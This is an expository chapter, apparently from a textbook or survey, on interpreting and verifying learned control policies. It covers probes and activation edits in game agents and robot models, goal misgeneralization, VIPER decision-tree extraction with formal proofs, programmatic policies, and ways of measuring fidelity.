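The probes could find only what the researchers had thought to look for. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained agent of the same design without using probes. They looked directly at its 96 *channels* (32 numbers per square in each of the three layers) and found that 59 of them represented future routes. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Part of this difference is due to the number of channels erased, but erasing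 a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%.

Editing the channels directly also redirected the agent more reliably than using probes, especially for the character's moves, where the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. A failed probe-based edit may therefore only mean that the probe was imprecise. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so even this unusually well-understood agent is only partly explained.

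### Robots and their instructions

Researchers now apply the same methods to robots controlled by much larger networks. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studies five of these models, with up to 7 billion parameters. One model could put a can of soup into a basket, but when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the model missed the table and put the soup on the floor.

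The first tests measured how far the models use their instructions. A linear probe could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy. Yet on one group of tasks, where the scene alone showed what to do, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of runs with an empty instruction, compared with 100% with the correct one. On another group, where the scene left the goal open, an empty instruction reduced success from 98% to 12%. Another model, π0.5, carried out the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to.

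The information in a network's activations may thus have little effect on what the robot does. This matters less if the goal is only a warning signal. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor π0.5 while it runs, which only requires that the activations predict the feature of interest.

Grant and colleagues then recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was in a different scene with different instructions. They did this at two late layers of the part that generates movements. The robot's movements resembled those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 runs, and it almost never completed the task in front of it. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

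The result was weaker for two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%. The second figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the arm's speed instead of the commanded actions. The numbers therefore depend on both the model's design and the measure used.

On a real robot arm, the researchers inserted activations recorded during a block-stacking task while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and vice versa. The arm carried out the inserted task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the insertion. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs, even if nothing was there.

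Grant and colleagues conclude that the models replay movements tied to fixed positions. The evidence is strong for the inserted activations but less conclusive about how the policy normally decides, because the activations were recorded in a scene where the object really was in the old position. A policy that finds the object and then converts its location into coordinates would produce the same result if someone inserted the coordinates afterwards. Without the insertion, the real arm did go to the object's new position. Ordinary tests in which someone moves the objects give better evidence of reliance on fixed positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small shifts reduced the success rate of two older models to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%.

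### Whether wide testing is enough

Someone who needs a reliable policy may not need to know how it decides. If it works in every condition in which it will run, the explanation makes no difference to the result. Testing also provides statistical evidence of reliability. A policy that fails in more than 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. This calculation doesn't depend on a theory of what goes on inside the network, and such theories can be wrong.

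CoinRun provides the best case for this view. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level during training was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. Researchers could diagnose and repair the fault without looking inside the network. Moving an object was also the most convincing test of the robots.

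But the repair worked because the researchers already suspected the position of the coin. Training the agent on levels with many different layouts and obstacles had not helped. A tester who doesn't know which feature matters faces a very large number of combinations, more than a million for just twenty features with two possible values each. The guarantee from 300 successful runs also applies only to conditions like those of the test, so 300 runs along the dirt road in the original direction would not have shown whether the policy could handle the way back.

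A little variation in the right feature may not be enough either. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

Testing is therefore sufficient when testers can sample the conditions of use and repeat the tests whenever those conditions change. A game or a fixed factory task may meet that requirement, but a car on public roads does not. For the car, knowing what the policy relies on helps testers decide what to test next. Driving ALVINN in the opposite direction revealed a problem, and examining its hidden units showed that the training data needed roads without a ditch on the right.

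Internal analysis has a weaker record of predicting unsuspected faults. Pomerleau's analysis exposed the network that could not turn left, but he had deliberately trained it without left turns. The best result of internal analysis so far is a repair to a Sokoban-playing agent that had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that the agent uses to extend a route from one square to the next. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let it hold longer routes in memory and solve a 40-by-40 level without further training.

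## Extracting a decision tree from a trained agent and verifying it

Sensitivity analysis and probes are ways to study the trained network itself. Another approach is to train a second, simpler policy to copy the network, using the same methods used to copy human drivers. Here the trained network is the expert, π*, and the learner is a decision tree.

The best-known method is VIPER (*verifiability via iterative policy extraction*), which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted trees mainly to prove properties of them, such as that a controller never lets the ball past. Copying a network was also easier than training a tree by trial and error. On the pole-balancing task cart-pole, an older method that retrained a tree at every step reached an average return of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

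### A network as the expert

DAgger's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. Unlike a human driver, a network can label a state in a fraction of a second without feedback from the car. In a simulator, it can also label the moments before a crash without any damage. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each to extract one tree for the Atari game Pong.

Besides choosing an action, a *deep Q-network*, the type of network used for Pong, outputs an estimated return for every available action. AggreVaTe has to let the expert finish the run to estimate the return of just one action.

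The expert and the learner can take different inputs. The Pong network received images of the screen, while the tree received seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the position and velocity of the ball. This makes the tree much easier to understand, because a reader would learn very little from a tree that tested single pixels.

The network can provide unlimited labels, but they can be bad in states it never encountered in training. Early trees play poorly and may reach such states. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that these states affect the tree's structure even if the network would never visit them.

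### VIPER step by step

1. *Roll out.* In the first round, the network plays several runs. In every later round, the latest tree plays.
2. *Label.* For each state visited, record the action the network would take.
3. *Aggregate.* Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. *Resample.* Draw a new training set from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).
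5. *Fit.* Grow a tree on the new training set with CART.
6. *Keep the best.* After the last round, compare all the trees and return the best one.

Apart from the fourth step, this is DAgger with the expert controlling the agent only in the first round. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the network chooses every action, and min Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes the worst possible action first and the network chooses every action after that. The weight w(s) is therefore the largest drop in expected return that a single wrong action in that state can cause.

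Suppose a recording contains 990 states on a wide straight, where the worst action loses 4 points, and ten at the edge of a cliff, where it loses 900. The cliff states are only 1% of the recording, but their total weight is 9,000, compared with 3,960 for the straight, so they make up about 69% of the resampled data. If the tree has only a few leaves, most of them will then go toward getting the cliff states right. On average, resampling has the same effect as multiplying each error by its weight, and it requires no change to CART.

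Many networks learn action probabilities and have no Q-function. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the Q-value. If a network steers left with probability 0.98 and right with probability 0.02, the two values differ by about 3.9, but at 0.55 and 0.45 they differ by only 0.2. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which extracts rules in the programming language Prolog, uses the margin between the network's two highest action scores when it runs VIPER for comparison. Both substitutes use the network's confidence to measure how much a choice matters. But a network may be very confident about a choice that has little effect on the outcome, and the tree will use leaves to reproduce it.

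### The Q-DAgger bound

The theory behind the weight concerns a more general algorithm, *Q-DAgger*. It begins with the loss V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), which is what the learner's own action costs if the expert takes over afterwards. Let ℓ(π) be the average of this loss over the states that π visits. Switching from expert to learner one step at a time, as in the proof of the uTε bound, gives an exact equation:

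J(π) − J(π*) = T × ℓ(π).

This loss is hard to minimise directly because it is generally not convex. Q-DAgger replaces it with the weight w(s) times a convex upper limit on the 0–1 loss, which is never smaller than the true loss. If DAgger runs with this new loss for enough rounds, then with high probability at least one of its policies satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_N + a term that stays roughly constant as T grows.

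Here ε_N is the lowest average weighted loss that any single policy in Π achieves on the states from all N rounds. DAgger's bound multiplies every mistake by u, the most points that one mistake can lose in any state when the expert acts afterwards. The new bound instead weights each mistake by the points that the worst action would lose in the state where it happens. If a policy errs in 5% of 1,000 steps, always on the straight, where the worst action loses 4 points, the weighted errors add up to 200 points. The corresponding figure in DAgger's bound is 45,000, because the cliff makes u = 900.

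The number of rounds needed grows with the square of the horizon times the square of the largest weight. If both are 30, that is 810,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

DAgger's guarantee requires an online learning algorithm with low regret, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that none exists for decision trees, so the method is only a heuristic for them. In each round, VIPER refits a tree to all the data collected so far. It uses CART, which chooses one split at a time and never revises it, so the tree may not be the best one for that round's data.

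### A corridor with two exits

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting disagreements can select the wrong policy. With a horizon of T = 30 and a constant α = 0.5, the example is a corridor of 19 squares numbered −9 to 9, and the agent starts on square 0. A hatch on square −8 leads down to a reward of 30, and square 9, at the right end, gives 30 − α = 29.5. Square −9, just beyond the hatch, gives nothing. The expert walks left to the hatch and goes down.

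Suppose the learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". Each takes ten moves to leave the corridor:

| Policy | Moves that differ from the expert's | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 9 | 29.5 |

"Always left" matches the expert perfectly until it walks past the hatch. It scores much higher than "always right" on agreement with the expert, yet it earns no reward. The loss V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) ranks the two policies correctly. On squares 0 to 7, a step to the right has zero loss because the expert could still turn round and reach the hatch in time. On square 8, the loss is 0.5. The total loss is 0.5 for "always right" and 30 for "always left".

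The weight in VIPER's fourth step does not fully preserve this advantage, because it reflects only the worst action. Here, trying to go down where there is no hatch ends the run with nothing, so the weight is 30 on every square from −8 to 8. The weighted disagreements come to 30 for "always left" and 270 for "always right", and resampling would still favour "always left", which earns nothing. If going down were possible only at the hatch, the weight would be 30 at the hatch, 0.5 on square 8 and zero on the squares between them, and resampling would favour "always right".

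Li and colleagues make this criticism in general terms, saying that VIPER separates right actions from wrong ones but does not compare the wrong ones with each other. Their method, Dpic, chooses the tree's splits according to how much reward each action would lose in each group of states. A leaf can then use an action that is wrong but nearly harmless. In Pong, with trees of at most 80 nodes, Dpic earned about as much reward as VIPER, and the states it visited were more like those the network visited. On a scale where 0 means identical, the difference was 0.09 for Dpic and 0.34 for VIPER.

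### How large the trees are

In Pong, the return is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given return with each method:

| Return in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree that plays perfectly needs about a tenth as many nodes with VIPER as with the other method. Raising the score from 20 to 21 requires a much larger tree with either method; with VIPER, the tree becomes six times as large.

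The tree for cart-pole needs only three nodes, one for a test and two for the possible actions. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes. It scores 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it is too large for a person to read.

A network that performs better may be harder for a tree to copy. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted a tree with at most 1,024 leaves to recordings of a HalfCheetah network. The network scored 8,898 and the tree scored 5,023. On Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the network scored 3,917 and the tree scored 1,815. On the easier tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, the tree and the network scored nearly the same.

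They then shrank the trees by removing rarely used branches, running the policy after each cut and undoing cuts that reduced performance too much. Sammut and colleagues did much the same in 1992, when they pruned their flight trees until the aircraft could no longer fly. The return does not fall steadily as a tree gets smaller. For a simulated lunar lander, it was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. These averages vary widely from run to run, so the order of neighbouring sizes means little, but the 32-leaf tree was at least no worse than the 116-leaf one.

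Saulières lists two extensions of VIPER. MAVIPER extracts trees for several agents that have to coordinate, and MoËT uses a mixture of trees, which matches the network more closely than a single VIPER tree.

### What a proof covers

Verifying a policy means stating a property precisely and having a program either prove it or find a case that violates it, called a *counterexample*. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) names three kinds of property: safety (the car never hits anything), robustness (small errors in the input don't change the action) and reachability (the task gets done). Unlike a test, which covers one run, a proof covers all of the infinitely many starting states in a region, but the proof holds only for the model of the environment that the program used.

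Robustness is the simplest to check because it needs no such model. A policy is robust to errors of size r in a given state if changing any of the inputs by up to r does not change the action. In a decision tree, each leaf covers a rectangular block of states, so the program only has to measure the distance to the nearest block with a different action.

For example, the three-test driving tree steers left when the car is 0.4 m right of centre and a bend is 15 m ahead. It would go straight if the bend were more than 20 m away, a change of 5 m. It would steer right if the car were more than 1 m left of centre, a change of 1.4 m. This decision is therefore robust to errors of up to 1.4 m in both readings.

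For the 769-node Pong tree, this calculation took under 3 seconds at each of five random states. Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on the same seven numbers and checked it at the same states with Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks. Four checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. The network's results were also much less precise. DAgger's larger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so tree size matters for verification as well as for reading. Reluplex dates from 2017 and newer tools exist for networks, so these times don't show how large the difference is today.

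### A proof that a player never loses

To prove a stronger property, Bastani and colleagues needed to know exactly how the game responds to each move. They didn't know this for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simplified version in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that achieved the maximum score of 250 steps in all 50 test games. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts.

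A program can verify an endless game by checking one cycle. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there without passing the paddle, the same argument applies to every later cycle. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so a cycle takes at most 2 × 20 = 40 steps. Between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, and the tree's tests are simple comparisons, so a losing cycle can be described by a long formula of linear inequalities. A general-purpose solver called Z3 can then decide whether such a cycle exists.

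Z3 found a losing cycle that had not appeared in fifty perfect games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

The researchers found two repairs. The first adds a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in a region of states where the tree had chosen a plainly bad one. The second makes the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. The first repair is a good argument for readable policies, since a person could see the fault and correct it with one extra rule. The second changes the game itself, so it is only possible if the designer also controls the equipment.

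The original network did not make this mistake, so it came from the copying. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults.

### Ten steps and two hundred

The cart-pole proof was much weaker. The controller had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that, under a linear approximation of the physics, the three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten of the task's 200 steps.

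König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tested how far one can rely on such a short proof. They used the standard version of the task, in which the cart must also stay within a fixed area, and extracted 21 trees with VIPER, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. They could not verify any of the trees for 200 steps, and for 20 of them they found actual starting positions from which the policy failed before step 200.

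The best trees had nearly perfect returns and passed the ten-step check. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million starting positions. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure. This failure rate hardly matters for a game, but a controller that starts millions of times a day would fail regularly.

The verification method follows whole regions of states through time. Say a car is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 m right of centre, and the tree steers left beyond 1 m, which moves the car 0.3 m to the left. The program splits the region at the tree's 1 m threshold. The part from 0.8 to 1 m stays where it is, and the part from 1 to 1.2 m moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 m. The program repeats this at each step and checks whether any part has left the safe area. With several features, a region's shape can become complicated, so the program encloses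 it in a slightly larger box. If no box ever leaves the safe area, this proves that the tree is safe from every state in the starting region. If one does, it may be a false alarm caused by the enlargement.

König and colleagues also use the failures for training. They trace each unsafe box back ten steps, to a point where the policy may still recover, and start half of the new practice runs from there. Then they verify the tree again. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proven safe from 64 to at least 93. Training from ordinary starting positions, with the same repeated verification, reached at least 85. Most attempts ended because the computer ran out of memory as the boxes multiplied, and no tree was proven safe for the full 200 steps. The average return also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

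The method did better on the underpowered-car task. In 53 of 60 attempts, it produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top of the hill within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. Ordinary training with repeated verification achieved this in 46 of 60, so repeated training and checking account for much of the success, and the choice of starting positions for a smaller part.

### From the tree to the network

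A proof about an extracted tree applies only to the tree. That is enough if the tree is the policy that will run, but if the network will run instead, someone has to show that the property also holds for the network.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted decision trees from networks that control a team of five simulated drones. The drones exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. The trees have about 1,800 tests each and choose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of recorded states. Farooq and Iqbal checked the trees with a program that calculates the probabilities of events, and the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. For example, the chance of a collision during a run is 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

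The networks disagree with the trees too often for this result to transfer to them. A network's collision probability can exceed its tree's by at most the chance that the two disagree at some point in the run. Adding up a disagreement rate of 2.1% per step over 200 steps gives an upper limit of 420% for that chance, which excludes nothing. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is reassuring, but it is an ordinary test that didn't require the trees. They also had to estimate the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recordings, so even the result for the trees is not a strict proof.

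### Programs as policies

A decision tree can only compare one reading at a time with a threshold, while a short program can also do arithmetic and remember earlier readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator.

A person first writes a *sketch*, which specifies what kind of program is allowed. For TORCS, the sketch allowed a choice between several controllers of a type common in engineering, which respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. The search had to find the conditions for choosing each controller and the numbers inside it. The search starts from a program that roughly imitates a trained network, and repeats three steps: drive with the program, have the network label the states the program reached, and look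 among similar programs for one that matches the labels better. It stops when the return no longer improves.

The steering program for one track, Aalborg, fits on a line. If p is the car's position across the track, with 0 on the centre line, it computes

steering = −0.97 × p − 0.05 × (sum of the last five values of p) − 49.98 × (latest change in p).

This gives −0.12 for a car that has stayed at p = 0.10 for five steps, and −0.63 for a car that has just moved from 0.10 to 0.11. A reader can see that the program responds much more strongly to sideways movement than to being off centre. This would be difficult to learn from the network, whose three main layers have 600 units each.

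Lap times show what the readable version costs, and how much it depends on the network:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program found without labels on its own states | no lap in 12 hours of search | no lap in 12 hours of search |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | no lap in 12 hours of search |

The third row shows drift again, because that search only saw the network's own laps.

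Verma and colleagues also tested each driver on two new tracks of similar difficulty for each training track. The programs finished all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. The programs may have succeeded partly because they drove more cautiously, since they were also slower and steered more smoothly on the original tracks. The sketch also helped by ruling out most of the peculiar strategies that a network can learn.

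They also proved a few properties. For instance, if the engine speed has hardly changed over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the track, because proving that would require a model of the car and the road.

### Trees trained for return

VIPER and Verma's search both copy a trained network, so if the network is bad, the copy will be too. A tree that learns directly from reward doesn't have this problem, but it is hard to train. The usual training methods improve a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a tree can't change by a tiny amount because each test uses a single variable, such as the pole's angle or its velocity, and can't shift gradually from one to another.

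*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO, a method that grows a new tree in each round instead of adjusting the old one. The first tree is a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. The program runs it for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. If pushing left worked well when the pole leaned left, the target probability for "left" in those states might rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The program then fits a new tree to these targets, which can now split on the pole's angle. It keeps the new tree only if it improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, the program returns the best tree found, with each leaf fixed to its most probable action.

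With at most 16 leaves per tree, neither method was better everywhere:

| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 306 | 367 | 494 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Navigation in 3D | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

VIPER did well wherever its teacher did. In the navigation task, neither VIPER nor its teacher ever reached the goal. The results are averages of only three training runs, and the cart-pole figures for both varied widely.

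SYMPOL, introduced by Marton, Grams and colleagues in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), adjusts a tree gradually. When the agent acts, each test gives a definite yes or no. When the program calculates how to improve the tree, it treats the same test as a smooth curve, so it can calculate which way to move the threshold. It also stores a score for every feature at every test, and the test uses the feature with the highest score. Small changes to the scores can add up until a different feature has the highest score. The resulting trees have about 50 nodes on average. Marton and colleagues argue that VIPER's trees, with up to around 1,000 nodes, are suitable for verification but not for reading.

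They call the loss in performance between a trained network and the tree extracted from it *information loss*. A tree trained directly has none, since the tree people read is the policy that was trained. But someone who already has a network and wants to know how it decides still has to extract a tree from it. Directly trained trees also still need verification. König and colleagues used SYMPOL trees as the starting point for their verified policies, and none of those trees was safe before they were modified.

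Programs have a similar conversion problem. Some methods train a blend of many possible programs, each with its own probability, and then keep only the most probable one. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) shows that this can discard branches the policy needed. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the return collapsed after this step and did not recover, although training continued for as long again. The paper's own method adds a penalty on entropy during training, which discourages spreading probability over many programs. Entropy is zero when a single program has all the probability. If it has fallen to 0.05 by the end of training, keeping only the most probable program discards at most 5% of the probability.

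For cart-pole, the method found a program with a single condition. With x for the cart's position, θ for the pole's angle and a dot for rate of change, it pushes left if

−0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1ẋ − 6.6θ − 2.3θ̇ > 0

and right otherwise, and it achieves the maximum score of 500. Apart from the small constant, this is the formula from classical control theory that Bratko's students failed to find in a week of programming.

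## Judging whether an extracted policy explains the original

Anyone who extracts a tree to learn how a network decides has to compare the two. That comparison involves four separate questions, each with its own measure:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the extracted policy do the task? | Its return, next to the original's |
| Does it choose the same actions? | Fidelity, on the original's states and on its own |
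| Does it use the same features? | Share of altered inputs for which both choose the same action |
| Can a person predict the original with it? | Share of the original's actions that readers predict correctly, with and without the extracted policy |

An extracted policy that does well on one question may still do poorly on the others. Bratko's numerical clone, for instance, balanced the pole well but did not move like its operator.

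### Return and fidelity

Suppose a network drives a 100-step course with an obstacle after 40 steps. The return is 100 for reaching the end and 0 otherwise. A tree copies the network everywhere except at the obstacle:

| State | Network's steps | Tree's steps | Network's action | Tree's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 70 | 30 | straight | straight |
| Bend ahead | 25 | 10 | left | left |
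| Obstacle ahead | 5 | 60 | right | straight |

The tree has a fidelity of 95% on the states the network visits. But when the tree drives, it runs into the obstacle and stays there, so its return is 0. The two policies agree in only 40 of the 100 steps on the states the tree visits.

On another course, the road is wide and has no obstacle. The network keeps correcting small deviations, while the tree lets the car run parallel to the centre line:

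| State | Network's steps | Tree's steps | Network's action | Tree's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left of centre | 40 | 80 | right | straight |
| Slightly right of centre | 40 | 0 | left | straight |
| Bend ahead | 20 | 20 | left | left |

Both policies reach the end and earn 100, yet the fidelity is 20% on either policy's states.

In symbols, if π is the original, π̃ the extracted policy and d a state distribution, then

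fidelity under d = P(π̃(s) = π(s)), with s drawn from d.

We need the network's state distribution to measure how well the tree predicts the network in operation, and the tree's state distribution to measure whether it would still agree with the network if it took over. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of state also helps. In the first example, the figures are 100%, 100% and 0%, which makes the problem at the obstacle obvious.

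Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report a similar case in *ReShap*, where they copied trained networks into decision trees and into logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features. For one network that controlled a simulated lunar lander, the tree matched 78.0% of the actions but achieved only 45.6% of the return. Logistic regression matched 73.0% of the actions and achieved 198.4% of the return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. Return is a sensible main measure for choosing a controller but not for choosing an explanation, since a copy that achieves nearly twice the original's return must behave differently.

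High fidelity can also mean very little. In both Atari games in that study, one of the networks took the same action at every step, so a copy only had to learn that action to reach 100%. If a car goes straight 90% of the time, the rule "always go straight" has a fidelity of 90%. A fidelity figure is easier to judge next to the fidelity of always choosing the most common action.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) object in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that methods such as VIPER optimize return and neglect fidelity. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return when the extracted tree differs from the original network. The penalty is a constant η times the squared difference between the probabilities they give an action. If the network steers left with probability 0.9 and the tree with probability 0.4, the penalty is 0.25η. After each round,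 FIPE keeps the new tree only if the return minus the penalties has improved.

They tested the method on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with ten training runs per method and 20 test games per run. Besides trees, they tried a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is harder to read:

| Extracted policy | Fidelity, 3 against 3 | Games won | Fidelity, 8 against 8 | Games won |
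|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battles, FIPE's tree had higher fidelity and won more games than the other trees. In the large ones, VIPER's tree and the support vector machine matched the network almost equally often, but one lost nearly every game and the other won almost four in five.

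In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) wrote the original policies by hand, so they knew exactly how those policies worked. In their simulation, 11 vehicles drove around tracks with junctions and chose among five levels of acceleration. One policy was itself a decision tree, with 39 leaves and six features. The other took more vehicles into account and used a feedback formula that no finite tree can reproduce exactly. A program built 308 candidate features, most of them irrelevant, from basic operations such as "find the next junction" and "subtract one speed from another". It then grew trees on 125,000 recorded decisions and pruned them.

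Even the smallest trees matched more than 90% of the controllers' actions on held-out data. For the controller with the formula, fidelity levelled off at about 97.5%. The researchers then let the trees drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and counted collisions and standstills. Over a wide range of sizes, the trees failed once or twice when copying the first controller and three or four times when copying the second. Medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones, possibly because they changed speed less often.

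The choice of features mattered much more than the size of the tree. A tree given the positions and headings of nearby vehicles, but nothing about junctions, could not drive at all. A tree trained only on the smallest track also did badly on the other tracks. Bewley and colleagues report how many features each tree used, but not how many of the six true features were among them, although their design would have made this easy to check.

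### Same actions, different features

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show which features the original uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The original outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. They agree in every case that occurs, but the explanation uses a feature that the original ignores. The bend and the marker board on the training track are such a pair.

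In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for this among networks trained on the same data. They cloned an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs before its fuel ran out, into 100 networks that differed only in their random starting point. A verification program found every state each network could reach and what the network would do there. Of the 100, 82 behaved identically.

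The researchers then ranked each network's input features by how strongly a small change in each feature affected the output. Some of the 82 networks responded more to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, while others responded more to the position. The differences were modest, and the same feature ranked first for every network in the published table. But a tree that perfectly copies one of the 82 networks on these states also copies the other 81, so its fidelity doesn't show which network's features it has captured.

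The networks stopped behaving alike when the task grew from five jobs to seven. Five of them then succeeded with probabilities of 0%, 0%, 18%, 94% and 100%. This is good evidence that networks that behave identically on one task can behave differently on another. It is weaker evidence that the differences in features caused this, because Gross and colleagues did not test whether the rankings predicted which networks would fail.

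The *Shapley value*, a popular measure of a feature's importance, can also be misleading when features always occur together. It is the average change in a policy's output when that feature becomes known, across every order in which the features could become known. In the version that Qian and colleagues define, unknown features take values consistent with the known ones.

Suppose a network steers left if and only if there is a marker board, and half of all states contain both a board and a bend, while the other half contain neither. Without information about either feature, the probability of steering left is 0.5. Learning that there is a board raises it to 1, and learning about the bend then adds nothing. The same happens in the reverse order, because a bend appears only with a board. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, even though the network ignores the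 bend.

Editing the images so that bends and boards no longer appear together gives a clearer answer. Suppose we erase the board from 50 images of a bend and add a board to 50 images of a straight. If the network responds to boards and the tree to bends, they will disagree on all 100 edited images, although they agreed on every original. The tree is then a poor account of what the network responds to. Editing the network's internal activations can further test whether it relies on a feature, but an ordinary tree has no comparable activations to edit.

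### Why a proof does not carry over

The tree that drove into the obstacle never steers right, and reading its leaves proves this for every possible state. But the network does steer right in the 5% of its states where the two policies differ. So a proof that a tree never takes an action applies to the network only if the network also avoids that action wherever the two disagree.

Fidelity measured on a sample cannot establish this. If the tree and the network agree in 3,000 independently drawn states, they could still disagree, at 95% confidence, in up to about 0.1% of states, and the forbidden action may occur in those. For properties of a whole run, such as never crashing, a single different action can also lead the network into states that the tree would never reach. A flaw in the tree may also be absent from the network, as with the losing cycle in VIPER's Pong tree.

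Proving something about the network requires verifying the network itself. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) did this for tiny networks. For each task, they generated 500 random queries about whether any state in a given region leads to an action in a given range. Even among these networks, the time needed to prove that no such state exists rose steeply with network size.

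### Studies with readers

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a tree, a list of rules and a drastically simplified network. The participants had to work out what each policy would do in five states. They rated the tree and the list easier to use than the network and finished sooner with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

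Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct. Their tree was also trained directly from reward, so the study tested whether people can follow a tree, not whether a tree helps them predict what a network will do.

Qian and colleagues used an extracted tree in a study with 50 participants. Each participant answered four questions about the video game Ms. Pac-Man by using the tree to work out an action. But the correct answer was the tree's action, not the network's. They also cut the published tree to three levels to make it legible, while the fidelity and return figures came from the full tree. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that participants could follow the tree they were given.

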